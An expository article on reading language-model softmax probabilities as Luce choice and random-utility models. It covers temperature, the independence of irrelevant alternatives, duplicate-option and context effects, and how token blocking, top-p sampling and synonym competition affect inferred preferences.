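# Reading softmax outputs as Luce choice and random utility

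## Softmax, choice probabilities and the question of preference

Softmax is a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to choose each word they write. The model computes a score for each possible next word, softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw based on those probabilities selects the word. Economists and psychologists have long used the same formula to describe a person who tends to pick the better option but sometimes picks a worse one. The formula also fits the throws of a loaded die, so its use in language models doesn't show that they have preferences. If a model's scores measured how much it values each answer, anyone able to see them could read its preferences directly, but showing that they do requires evidence beyond the formula.

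### From scores to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how it gets from a text to the next token. The network takes in the text so far and computes one real number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. A setting known as the temperature, T, divides every logit beforehand, so the probability of token x is

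p(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Σ exp(u(y)/T)

where u(x) is the logit of x and the sum runs over all tokens y. A program draws one token with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network then scores the whole vocabulary afresh.

Take just two tokens, with logits 1 and 0, at temperature 1. The exponentials are 2.718 and 1, their total is 3.718, and the probabilities come out at 0.73 and 0.27. Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the logits and gives 0.88 and 0.12. Raising it to 2 gives 0.62 and 0.38. Jurafsky and Martin work through a slightly larger case, the words that might follow "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

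| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The term "temperature" comes from thermodynamics, where a hot system moves through many states and a cold one stays near those of lowest energy. As the softmax temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches one.

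Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, relative to the temperature. If u is the logit and T the temperature, the odds of token x against token y, p(x)/p(y), equal exp((u(x) − u(y))/T). Adding 100 to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling both the logits and the temperature. Every token with a finite logit gets a probability above zero, even if it would make a nonsensical continuation, unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens, as some do.

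In the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A high logit at this stage is a forecast, so "all" gets a higher logit than "the" because the phrase usually continues that way. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and produce the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. A finished model's logits therefore mix forecasts of text with the effects of human approval. They could still also work as utilities, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

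### Menus, preferences and utilities

In economics, a preference is a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other (ties count). Transitive means that if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee is at least as good as juice, then tea is at least as good as juice. Someone who thinks coffee is better than tea, juice is better than coffee, and tea is better than juice has no preference in this sense.

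A utility is a number attached to each option, higher for better ones. With finitely many options, every complete and transitive ranking has utilities that match it, and any list of utilities gives such a ranking. If a chooser always picks the best available option, only the order of the utilities matters, so 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choices as 100, 2 and 1. Under softmax, the sizes of the gaps also matter, because they determine how often the chooser picks a worse option.

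A menu is the set of options from which one is chosen on an occasion. Because choices can vary between occasions, the natural way to record them is with a stochastic choice function, which gives the probability of choosing each option from each menu. For tea, coffee and juice, it covers three menus of two drinks and one menu of all three. *Random Utility* (Strzalecki, 2025) starts from the observation that people's choices are random both in psychologists' experiments on perception and in economists' experiments on choice.

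The simplest counterpart for a language model is a prompt that lists labelled options and asks for one letter in reply. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses such prompts about investments. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and for option B the figures are 12% and 20%. The logits of the tokens "A" and "B" then give the odds between the two portfolios.

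### Scores as utilities, sampling as noise

This reading treats the logits as the model's utilities and the random draw as noise around an attempt to maximize them. In Buchanan and Foster's exact statement of it, a chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing each option is exactly the softmax formula, with temperature as the scale of the shocks. Economists who apply this model to people have to infer the utilities from choices. A researcher with access to a language model's internals can record them directly, which is a large part of the reading's appeal.

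Inferring a stable preference from logits requires a further assumption. Buchanan and Foster suppose that a logit equals the option's utility times a positive constant, plus a term common to all tokens in the prompt, and that the constant stays the same from prompt to prompt. They say the conditions for a stable preference are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture", so they test whether they hold.

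*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits the same formula to a model's choices at temperature zero, where sampling adds hardly any variation. There, the noise represents unmeasured differences between the dilemmas. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) treats inverse temperature as a measure of how strongly choices respond to value. It favors softmax over probit, the version with Gaussian noise, because softmax makes the log odds linear in the difference in value. This is a good reason for an analyst to choose softmax, but it is not evidence about what happens inside the chooser.

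The idea of noisy comparison goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a judgment between two stimuli as a comparison of two fluctuating inner quantities. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax form from an axiom about ratios of choice probabilities, and in 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived it from the maximization of randomly perturbed utilities. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak for a method that would work on real data. Physicists already knew the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior, adopted it under the name of Boltzmann rationality. Language models use the formula to produce output probabilities, and its two-option form, the Bradley–Terry model, is used in training on human feedback, as *Inverse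 Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes. In that training it describes the choices of the human raters, so its use there is not evidence about whether the language model has preferences of its own.

The exact match between formula and model also holds only for a single token. Anthropic returns an error to users who set a non-default temperature on its models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Release notes* (2026) describe newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning users cannot switch off. When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, the probability of a final "A" is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, with a separate softmax at the end of each version. Researchers can still estimate that probability by asking many times and counting the answers, but it is no longer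 one softmax over one list of logits. Buchanan and Foster used only models that answer without reasoning first.

### Why one menu proves nothing

Take any probabilities over a single menu, all of them above zero, and let the logarithm of each probability be the utility of its option. Feed these utilities into softmax at temperature 1. The exponential undoes the logarithm, the total is one, and the original probabilities come back. (At any other temperature, multiply the logarithms by T first.)

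A spinner whose sectors for tea, coffee and juice cover 50, 30 and 20 percent of the circle fits the model of a noisy maximizer exactly, with the logarithms of those probabilities (−0.69, −1.20 and −1.61) as its "utilities". A spinner with equal sectors fits too, as a chooser indifferent between the drinks. A language model already has logits that can serve as utilities, but so does an untrained network with random weights, and its outputs can also be represented exactly as noisy maximization. Ranking the options within one prompt doesn't help establish a preference either. Any list of real numbers has an order, so, as Buchanan and Foster point out, the ranking within a single prompt is transitive by construction.

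Economists ran into a version of this problem in game theory. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players respond noisily to their payoffs and to one another's noise, had matched laboratory behavior so well that some researchers wanted it to replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that the model can match any behavior in a single game, provided every action has some chance of being played and the analyst may choose the distribution of the noise. This is true even if the noise terms average zero and are independent across actions.

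Their construction also covers one person choosing alone. Suppose option 1 is worth 0 and option 2 is worth 1, yet the person takes option 1 nine times in ten. Let the shock to option 1 be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero, and give option 2 no shock. Nine times in ten, option 1 then comes to 1.5, which is more than option 2's value of 1. A strong tendency to take the worse option is therefore consistent with maximizing under errors that average to zero.

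Haile and colleagues fix the utilities and adjust the noise. They also cite a 1994 result by Steven Berry for the opposite case, which shows that when the noise is fixed, some set of utilities will reproduce any given probabilities over the menu. The logarithm trick is the special case with Gumbel noise. More data doesn't get around either result, because a million repetitions of the same prompt would only estimate the probabilities more precisely, and either method can fit them whatever they are.

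Choices from a single menu can test a random utility model if the utilities and the noise distribution are both fixed in advance. Suppose we had independent grounds for assigning tea, coffee and juice utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would then require the odds of tea against coffee to equal the odds of coffee against juice, at any temperature. The spinner fails this test because its odds are 1.67 and 1.5. In some experiments on people, the payoffs are sums of money and the analyst is willing to treat them as utilities. We have no such independent values for a language model's choice of drink or portfolio, so we have to infer the utilities from the same choices they are supposed to explain.

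### What several menus add

Data can contradict the claim that the same utilities hold on every menu. With three drinks, the stochastic choice function contains five independent probabilities, one for each pair and two for the menu of three. Fixed utilities at a fixed temperature have only two free numbers, the gap between tea and coffee and the gap between coffee and juice. Once the data have set those two, the remaining three probabilities are predictions. The number of independent probabilities grows much faster than the number of gaps. Four options give 17 probabilities and three gaps, and five options give 49 probabilities and four gaps.

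Suppose a model picks tea over coffee with probability 0.73 and splits evenly between coffee and juice. At temperature 1, the utilities must be 1 for tea and 0 for coffee and juice, up to an added constant. The model should then pick tea over juice with probability 0.73, and from all three drinks it should pick tea with probability 0.58 and coffee and juice with 0.21 each. If it instead picks tea with probability 0.40, coffee with 0.40 and juice with 0.20 from the three-drink menu, the utility gap between tea and coffee is 1 on the tea-coffee menu but 0 on the three-drink menu. Softmax still fits each menu separately, but no single set of utilities fits both.

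An analyst could reconcile the model with contrary data by letting the utilities depend on the menu. But the analyst could then fit any positive choice probabilities by setting each option's utility, menu by menu, to the logarithm of its probability. The reading is therefore testable only if the utilities stay the same across menus.

Softmax does not guarantee that the gap between the logits for tea and coffee stays the same when juice is added to the list. Adding juice changes the prompt, and the network computes every logit again from the new text. The gap may or may not change, and checking requires comparing the results from the two prompts. Luce's work centers on the condition that the odds between two options stay constant whatever else is on offer. This condition is strict, and a chooser with perfectly stable tastes can violate it if their choices contain a different kind of noise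 from the kind that produces Luce's rule.

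## Luce's choice rule and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's condition is easiest to see in a choice that can go in stages. In a café that serves tea, coffee and juice, a customer can pick one of the three outright, or can settle on a hot drink first and then choose between tea and coffee. The choice axiom that Luce published in 1959 requires tea to be equally likely either way. Write p(x, A) for the probability of choosing x from menu A, and p(B, A) for the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in a smaller menu B. Then for every option x in B,

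p(x, A) = p(B, A) × p(x, B)

Suppose a customer chooses tea half the time, coffee a third of the time and juice a sixth. The probability of choosing a hot drink is 5/6, so under Luce's rule the customer must choose tea with probability 3/5 when juice sells out, because 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2. Luce thought this reasonable for simple decisions. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that he expected the result of complex decisions to depend on how people sort the options into categories along the way.

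The axiom amounts to constant odds. Take two options x and y in B and write out the equation for each. Both contain the factor p(B, A), so dividing one by the other removes it:

p(x, A) / p(y, A) = p(x, B) / p(y, B)

This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Conversely, IIA implies the choice axiom. If the odds between any two options in B are the same on menus A and B, then every option in B has a probability on A that is the same multiple of its probability on B. The probabilities on B add up to one, so the multiple must be p(B, A), as the axiom requires.

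Luce also assumed positivity, meaning that each option in a pair has some chance of being chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, show that under the axiom every option on a larger menu then has some chance too. If juice had probability zero on the three-drink menu, applying the axiom to tea and juice would give 0 = p(tea, menu) × p(juice, pair). Since p(juice, pair) is above zero, p(tea, menu) would have to be zero. The same argument gives coffee probability zero, so the three probabilities would sum to zero instead of one.

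### Luce's theorem

A chooser satisfies positivity and the choice axiom exactly when each option x has a positive weight v(x) such that, on every menu A,

p(x, A) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

where the sum runs over the options in A. To prove it, pick any option r as a reference and give it weight 1. Let the weight of every other option be its odds against r when the two are alone on the menu. Now take two options x and y from any menu A. On the menu of x, y and r, the odds against r are v(x) for x and v(y) for y, so the odds of x against y are v(x)/v(y). By IIA they are the same on A. The probabilities on A are therefore proportional to the weights, and dividing each weight by the total gives the formula. Conversely, the formula makes the odds v(x)/v(y) on every menu, which is IIA.

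With juice as the reference, the café customer's weights are 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice. Their logarithms, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, are utilities that give the same probabilities through softmax at temperature 1. Using coffee as the reference instead makes the weights 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Choices therefore determine the weights only up to a common factor and, at a fixed temperature, the utilities only up to an added constant.

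Experimenters rarely have data from every menu. If the data cover only pairs, the choice axiom places no constraint on them, because the only smaller menus inside a pair hold a single option. Luce's rule still implies the product rule. For example, if the odds of choosing tea over coffee are 3 to 2 and the odds of choosing coffee over juice are 2 to 1, the odds of choosing tea over juice must be 3 to 1. Equivalently, the circular pattern in which tea beats coffee, coffee beats juice and juice beats tea must be as likely as its reverse. With these odds, each has probability 1/10.

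*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) extends the product rule to any collection of menus. Choices fit Luce's rule if and only if, along every closed chain of overlapping menus, the product of the choice probabilities is the same in both directions. Suppose an experimenter offers tea, coffee and juice together, and also offers each of them separately against water. If people choose tea over water more often than they choose coffee over water, the rule requires them to choose tea more often than coffee from the menu of three. Without that menu there is no closed chain, so any result fits the rule. Asking a language model only to compare various drinks with water therefore can't test whether it follows Luce's rule.

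Gaps between menus also limit which weights we can compare. If one set of questions covers only tea and coffee and another covers only juice and water, Luce's rule doesn't let us compare tea with juice.

### Options with zero probability

A sampling program that cuts off unlikely tokens gives some options a probability of exactly zero. Other options can be missing from a sample by chance. An option with a probability of 0.01 will not appear in 100 independent draws about 37 percent of the time.

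Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, illustrate the difficulty with a drinker named Alice, who sometimes chooses beer over wine and sometimes soda over beer, but never soda over wine. Under Luce's rule, Alice would never choose soda over wine only if soda had a weight of zero, and then she could never choose it over beer. They repair the rule by adding a first stage that removes some options before Luce's formula applies to the rest. In the most general version, the first stage can remove any option. In a narrower version, it removes options that another available option dominates. In the narrowest, one option dominates another when the ratio of its weight to the other's exceeds a threshold. Weights of 9 for wine, 3 for beer and 1 for soda, with a threshold of 4, reproduce Alice's choices.

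According to Horan's *Extended Luce Rules*, Luce had already dealt with the problem. The second part of Luce's 1959 axiom covers menus with an option that is never chosen over some other option on the menu. Deleting the losing option must leave the remaining probabilities unchanged. Alice can satisfy this by choosing between wine and beer as if the soda were not there. Horan also offers a reading in which the zero probabilities only reflect a small sample, and a chooser who follows the original rule seems to ignore the options that happened not to be chosen.

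### The axiom as a standard of rationality

In economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference is a similar condition for choices without randomness. Suppose a diner would be happy to order either steak or fish from a menu that also has chicken and pasta. If the kitchen runs out of fish and pasta, the diner should still order steak, and chicken should not become acceptable. More generally, if a menu shrinks and some of the acceptable options remain, exactly those options should be acceptable on the smaller menu. Choices meet this condition on all finite menus if and only if the acceptable options are always the highest-ranked ones available in a single complete and transitive ranking.

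Luce regarded the choice axiom as the probabilistic counterpart of such a principle, and in 1977 called it a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved a result that makes this precise. They drop positivity and keep the axiom in the form p(x, A) = p(B, A) × p(x, B). A chooser satisfies it if and only if two conditions hold. First, the options with nonzero probability obey the weak axiom, so they are the best ones on the menu according to some ranking. Second, when the menu shrinks, the probabilities of the best options that remain are each divided by their total, as in conditional probability. Such a chooser first finds the best options and then breaks ties among them with fixed Luce weights.

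This is good support for the axiom as a requirement of consistency, but weaker support for reading softmax probabilities as preferences. Softmax gives every option a nonzero probability, so the set of options that might be chosen is always the whole menu. The weak axiom then holds automatically, and the ranking in the theorem treats all the options as tied. Luce's axiom then constrains only how ties are broken. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the weights may reflect information that affects the choice but has no place in a rational assessment of the options. They also call positivity unduly restrictive, because it permits the choice of dominated options.

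Luce's choice axiom is easy to satisfy without assessing the options. A spinner with unequal sectors for tea, coffee and juice satisfies it if we spin again whenever it lands on a drink that has sold out, because the results then have exactly the conditional probabilities that the axiom requires.

The risk of being exploited is a common argument for consistent choice, but it doesn't single out IIA, even for choices without randomness. Someone who will pay a little to swap coffee for tea, tea for juice and juice for coffee can be charged for these swaps repeatedly until they run out of money, which economists call a money pump. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2007), in *A Theory of Choice by Elimination*, give a weaker condition for non-random choices that also rules out money pumps.

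### Duplicate options

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection in 1960. In a simplified version, a shop sells a recording of Debussy's string quartet and a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony. A music lover likes them equally and picks each half the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor, which the music lover likes just as much. The odds are even in every pair, so the three weights are equal.

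| Menu | Debussy | First Beethoven | Second Beethoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recordings | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Three recordings, under Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three recordings, if the duplicates share | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under Luce's rule, the chance of choosing Beethoven rises from 1/2 to 2/3 just because the shop stocks a second recording of the symphony. It seems more sensible to choose between the composers first and then between the conductors. But then the odds of Debussy against the first Beethoven recording rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

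In Debreu's own version, the music lover prefers Beethoven to Debussy. If they choose Beethoven from the pair with probability 0.6, and two recordings of the symphony split that share equally, the probabilities become 0.4 for Debussy and 0.3 for each Beethoven recording, so Debussy becomes the most frequent choice. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) distinguishes Luce's condition from a weaker form of IIA, which allows the odds between two options to change as long as the one chosen more often stays the same. The music lover also violates the weaker form, because adding the second recording makes Debussy more likely to be chosen than the first recording.

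Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. If the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, Luce's rule predicts that driving will fall to a third of trips. With nine buses that differ only in color, it would fall to a tenth.

Luce's rule cannot represent degrees of similarity between options, because it assigns each option a single number. A defender of the axiom can reply that the two buses are one option, as are two wordings of the same answer in a prompt to a language model. This reply works for perfect duplicates, but it helps less when the red bus leaves five minutes later or stops a little closer to the office, because the buses are then different options that still compete mainly with each other.

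### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model that accounts for similarity between options. It treats each option as a set of weighted aspects, such as being convenient or good for the environment. The chooser picks an aspect at random with probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. If the commuter picks convenience first, they eliminate both buses and drive. If they pick the environment first, they eliminate the car, and the two buses split the probability of that case.

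For three options A, B and C, let u(a) be the total weight of the aspects that only A has, u(ab) the weight of those that A shares with B alone, and so on. Let K be the sum of all these weights. Aspects that all three share eliminate nothing, so they drop out. The probability of choosing A is then

p(A) = [u(a) + u(ab) × p(A, {A, B}) + u(ac) × p(A, {A, C})] / K

The first term covers the cases where an aspect unique to A is selected, so A is chosen immediately. The other two cover the cases where an aspect eliminates one rival and leaves A to compete with the other.

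In the recordings example, suppose Debussy has one unique aspect of weight 1. The two Beethovens share an aspect of weight 0.9, and each has a unique aspect of weight 0.1 for its conductor. The odds are still even between any two recordings. With all three available, K is 2.1, so Debussy's probability is 1/2.1, or about 0.48, and each Beethoven's is about 0.26. If the conductors made no difference, the probabilities would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the Beethovens shared nothing, all three would be 1/3. Luce's rule is the special case of elimination by aspects in which no two options share an aspect that the third lacks.

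Tversky called the pattern in which a new option takes more from similar options than from the rest the similarity effect. *The quirks of human decisions*, from Exploring Economics, reports that in his experiment elimination by aspects did better for choices among gambles and among applicants, but not for judgments about dot patterns. IIA may therefore hold reasonably well for simple stimuli and fail when people weigh several attributes.

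### Attraction and compromise effects

Adding an option can make people choose one of the existing options more often. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate this attraction effect with laptops. Model A weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch display, and model B weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch display. Suppose buyers choose each about equally often, and the shop then adds model D, which weighs 3.5 pounds and has a 13-inch display. D is heavier than B and has the same size display, but it is lighter than A. In many experiments with this structure, people chose the option in B's position more often after the inferior option was added. Researchers have found the effect with gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates.

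The effect does not seem to arise only because participants care little about hypothetical products or misunderstand their attributes. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, cites two studies in which people played a gamble they had selected and received the winnings, and the effect persisted. Explaining the attributes in more detail weakened it but did not remove it.

Simonson proposed that people who can't tell which option they prefer look for a reason they could give for choosing one. "B is plainly better than D" is such a reason, and it holds however much a person cares about display size. The same idea led Simonson to predict a compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when a new alternative makes it the middle one, and the experiments supported the prediction. Participants were roughly indifferent when they chose between any two of three cameras that ranged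 from low price and quality to high. When they saw all three, they chose the middle one more often than either extreme. Under Luce's rule, even odds in every pair would give each camera a third of the choices. Both effects tended to be stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others.

The compromise effect opposes the similarity effect. A new camera should take sales mainly from the one most similar to it, but that similar camera can gain on the more distant one by becoming the middle option. Rieskamp and colleagues show that elimination by aspects can produce neither the compromise effect nor the attraction effect. Models in which preferences build up over time as attention moves between attributes, such as decision field theory, can produce all three effects because they let an option's appeal depend on what it is compared with, which Luce's rule excludes.

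### What a violation shows

If adding a third option really changes the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, the chooser doesn't follow Luce's rule but may still have a ranking of the options.

A person with a fixed ranking can violate IIA by sometimes choosing carelessly. Say they always rank tea above coffee and coffee above juice. They take the best available drink seven times in ten, and otherwise pick any of the available drinks at random. From tea and coffee, they take tea with probability 0.85 and coffee with 0.15. From all three, they take tea with probability 0.80 and the others with 0.10 each. Adding juice raises the odds of tea against coffee from about 5.7 to 8, which violates IIA even though the ranking and the rate of carelessness stay the same.

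Real choices can violate Luce's rule. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer in which people chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles had an average payoff of zero, but one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the other of 50 cents. When the sure amount was a loss of 1 cent, people took the low-risk gamble 75 percent of the time and the high-risk gamble 56 percent, so under Luce's rule the low-risk gamble must have the larger weight. When the sure amount was a gain of 1 cent, they took the low-risk gamble 30 percent of the time and the high-risk gamble 50 percent, so the low-risk gamble must have the smaller weight.

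No set of weights fits these results, but ranking the options by average payoff fits them fairly well. Most people chose either gamble over the sure loss, most chose the sure gain over the low-risk gamble, and choices in the last comparison were evenly split. Busemeyer and James Townsend attributed the pattern to how hard the options are to compare. A difference of 1 cent is easy to notice when a gamble varies by 5 cents and hard to notice when it varies by 50. The noise therefore depends on the pair of options, which Luce's rule does not allow.

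Debreu's music lover could also be maximizing on every visit, preferring Beethoven on some days and Debussy on others. Random utility models allow for this by letting the ranking itself vary. The attraction effect is harder to reconcile with maximization, because adding an inferior laptop cannot move another laptop to the top of an existing ranking. The buyers in that case still clearly prefer B to D, and the difficulty is only in comparing A and B.

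If a language model had the careless tea drinker's choice probabilities, its logit for tea would exceed its logit for coffee by 1.73 on the prompt with two drinks and by 2.08 on the prompt with three. Because this gap changes, the logits could not be fixed utilities. Tea would still have the highest logit on both prompts, so a researcher who checked only the top-ranked drink would miss the change.

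## What counts as an option and a menu for a language model

After every prompt, softmax spreads probability over a language model's whole vocabulary, even if the researcher has a smaller menu in mind. Researchers can shrink the menu by deleting answers afterwards, in which case independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds automatically. They can also block tokens as the model writes, but then IIA can fail for mechanical reasons. If they instead list fewer options in the prompt, whether IIA holds is an open question.

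### Deleting, blocking and listing

Suppose a model completes the sentence "I would most like to live in". Its first token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "Boston" with probability 0.4, and "New" is followed by "York" or "Jersey" with equal probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so New York and New Jersey get 0.3 each and Boston gets 0.4. We now want to remove New Jersey from the menu.

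| Menu | New York | New Jersey | Boston | Odds of New York to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3 to 4 |
| New Jersey deleted afterwards | 0.43 | – | 0.57 | 3 to 4 |
| New Jersey blocked during writing | 0.60 | – | 0.40 | 3 to 2 |
| Only New York and Boston listed in the prompt | ? | – | ? | ? |

Deletion leaves the prompt unchanged and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.7. Dividing two probabilities by the same number doesn't change their odds, so IIA holds for any model, even an untrained network with random weights. Sampling complete answers and redrawing whenever the answer is "New Jersey" gives the same probabilities.

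Blocking works one token at a time. Programmers use it to make models write valid code. At each step, a program sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer to zero and rescales the rest. "New" can still lead to New York, so it keeps its 0.6. At the next step the program blocks "Jersey", which makes "York" certain. New York inherits New Jersey's whole share and overtakes Boston, much as the blue bus inherits the red bus's passengers. But here the two options go together only because they start with the same token. (This kind of blocking breaks IIA but still fits a random utility model.)

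Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *AdapTrack*. Blocking divides an answer's original probability by the share of probability on the tokens still permitted at each step on the way to it. For New York the shares are 1 and 0.5, so its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while Boston's does not change. In their real example, a model completes a line of code that should compute the rank of a matrix. It gave 57.44 percent to the function name "matrix_rank", 19.21 percent to "linalg.matrix_rank" and 0.20 percent to "matrix_power", which does something else. When "matrix_rank" was blocked because it no longer exists in the current version of the software, "matrix_power" rose to 57.70 percent and "linalg.matrix_rank" stayed near 20. The odds between these two names went from 96 to 1 in favor of the correct one to almost 3 to 1 against it.

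Blocking can even create an apparent preference where the model has none. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) takes a model that writes three binary digits at random and permits only strings with exactly one 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely without blocking, but with it the model writes 100 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that avoiding this distortion requires multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish a permitted answer. In the city example, "New" then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "Boston" has 0.4, which restores the odds of 3 to 4. If every option is a single token, such as a letter, blocking and deletion give identical results.

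Listing the options in the prompt is the only one of these methods in which the network processes the menu, so the gaps between logits may change when the list does. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) sorted customer messages by topic and measured how far the log odds between two topics moved when they added a third. The typical shift was 0.01 to 0.03 with a model that scores each topic separately and then rescales, and 0.7 to 1.1 with a model that had all the topics in its prompt. A shift of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7. The first model's small shifts aren't evidence of a stable preference, because a score computed without the other options as input can't depend on them.

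Listing options in the prompt doesn't confine the model to them. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the option labels, though most of the other models put almost none there. Researchers usually drop these other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities, so they restrict the options once by listing them in the prompt and again by deleting tokens from the output.

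### Options that the sampler removes

Many programs shorten the menu by default. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give every other token a logit of minus infinity. *DoubtLess* (2026) cites the recommended settings for reasoning with Alibaba's Qwen3 models: a temperature of 0.6, then top-k with k = 20, then top-p with p = 0.95.

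Top-p sampling breaks positivity, which Luce's theorem needs. Suppose a model's probabilities follow Luce's rule with weights of 20 for tea, 4 for coffee and 1 for juice, and the program then applies a p of 0.95. When the menu is juice and coffee, juice has a probability of 0.20 and the program keeps it. When the menu is juice and tea, juice has a probability of 0.048, and the program removes it because tea alone exceeds 0.95. The model therefore sometimes picks juice over coffee and coffee over tea, but never juice over tea, which is the same pattern as Alice's choices among beer, wine and soda.

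Alice's choices fit a repaired Luce rule in which one option removes another if its weight is larger by a big enough factor. Top-p sampling doesn't always fit that rule. Suppose the weights are 50 for tea, 46 for coffee and 4 for juice. Juice is kept when the only other option is tea (where its probability is 0.07) or coffee (0.08), but it is removed when both are available, because together they reach 0.96. Since neither drink removes juice on its own, only the most general version of the repair, which lets the first stage remove any option, can describe the result. Buchanan and Foster avoided the problem by setting p to 1.

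Some zeros come only from rounding. Jev, the commercial decision model that Rajput and colleagues mainly studied, outputs probabilities rounded to the nearest 0.01, and a third of the probabilities in their pilot were exactly zero. They added 0.005 to each probability before computing log odds, and checked that doubling this amount didn't change their conclusions.

### Contents, not tokens

A model asked for the most populous country in North America can answer "USA", "United States" or "United States of America". These wordings compete for a fixed total of probability, so each can look unlikely even if the answer is very likely, a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" came out ahead when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.". If the logarithms of these probabilities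 were taken as utilities, the model's utility for the country would depend on how its name is written.

The option should therefore be the content, and its probability the sum over all the ways of expressing it. Buchanan and Foster do this on a small scale when they add up the variants of a label with and without a leading space. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a patient assessment. One prompt gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. If "routine follow-up" has 0.25 both times, it is less probable than "urgent review" on the first prompt and more probable on the second. But the two urgent phrases mean the same thing and total 0.60 on both prompts, so the urgent option remains more probable than the routine one. The probability of each phrase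 must also include the probability that the text stops there. Otherwise the probability of "New York" would include that of "New York Times".

Adding up the probabilities of a city's different wordings makes it harder to interpret temperature as noise. Suppose that at temperature 1 "Boston" has probability 0.4 and the single tokens "NY" and "NYC" have 0.3 each. New York is then the more likely city, at 0.6. Its share falls to 0.53 at temperature 0.5, and at 0.25 Boston leads with 0.61, because a low temperature favors the most likely single token. If temperature only scaled the noise around fixed utilities for the two cities, lowering it would make New York more likely.

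*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between synonyms cannot change the top answer if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. With 0.50 and 0.30 on two listed answers and 0.10 on synonyms of one or the other, the first stays ahead. But the odds between them, counting synonyms, could be anywhere between 5 to 4 and 2 to 1, so the competition still matters for Luce's condition, which is about odds.

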